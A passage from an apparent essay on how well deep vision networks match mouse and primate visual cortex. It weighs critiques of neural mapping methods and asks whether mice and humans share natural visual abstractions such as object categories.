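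This convincingly answers the claim that flexible maps can never distinguish networks, but the criticism still applies to scores that used only one direction, including most of those for mice. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse direction also has a weakness. Researchers record only a sample of an animal's neurons, and if the sample lacks the neurons for colour, a network that represents colour will look like a poor match.

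Two other results count against the objection. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (2025) found that the layers of different vision networks correspond in the same order under much stricter measures, so the flexible map did not create that correspondence. Nayebi and colleagues reached the same general conclusions about mice using RSA, which involves no fitted weights. The broad ranking of networks is therefore fairly reliable, though small differences in score are not.

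### What mice and primates have in common

The layers that best predict mouse neurons lie about a third of the way through a typical network, according to Conwell and colleagues. The features in these layers are more complex than edges but far from the categories in the final layers. Primates also have features at this level, along with later visual areas that match the network's later layers. Both mice and primates process shape and motion separately, at least roughly.

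These are reasonable candidates for very general natural abstractions. Any world of solid, moving objects has boundaries and textures for an eye to detect, and separating what a thing is from where it is going should be useful to most animals. But mice and monkeys may have inherited this organisation from a common mammalian ancestor. Much of the fit also appears in untrained networks, so some of it must come from wiring. The dimensions that trained networks share with human brains, and the advantage Raugel and colleagues found for everyday photographs, concern only humans, so they can't establish what mice have in common with us.

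The comparison provides almost no evidence either way about categories such as dogs or chairs. Most of the mice were passively viewing flat pictures, and *Moculus*, a paper on a virtual-reality system for mice, reports that mice understand such pictures poorly. In its experiments, mice learned to tell visual scenes apart more than 200 times faster when the scenes had natural depth.

Mice can learn categories. In *Mouse visual cortex areas represent perceptual and semantic features*, Goltstein, Reinert and colleagues (2021) trained mice to sort visual patterns, and the mice applied what they had learned to new examples. Neurons changed most in the postrhinal area, which is not among the six areas that Nayebi and colleagues modelled. A much better test would be to record from that area while mice move among solid objects that matter to them, such as food, nests and predators. If untrained mice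 and monkeys grouped those objects in the same way despite their different eyes and needs, shared early vision would no longer be a sufficient explanation.
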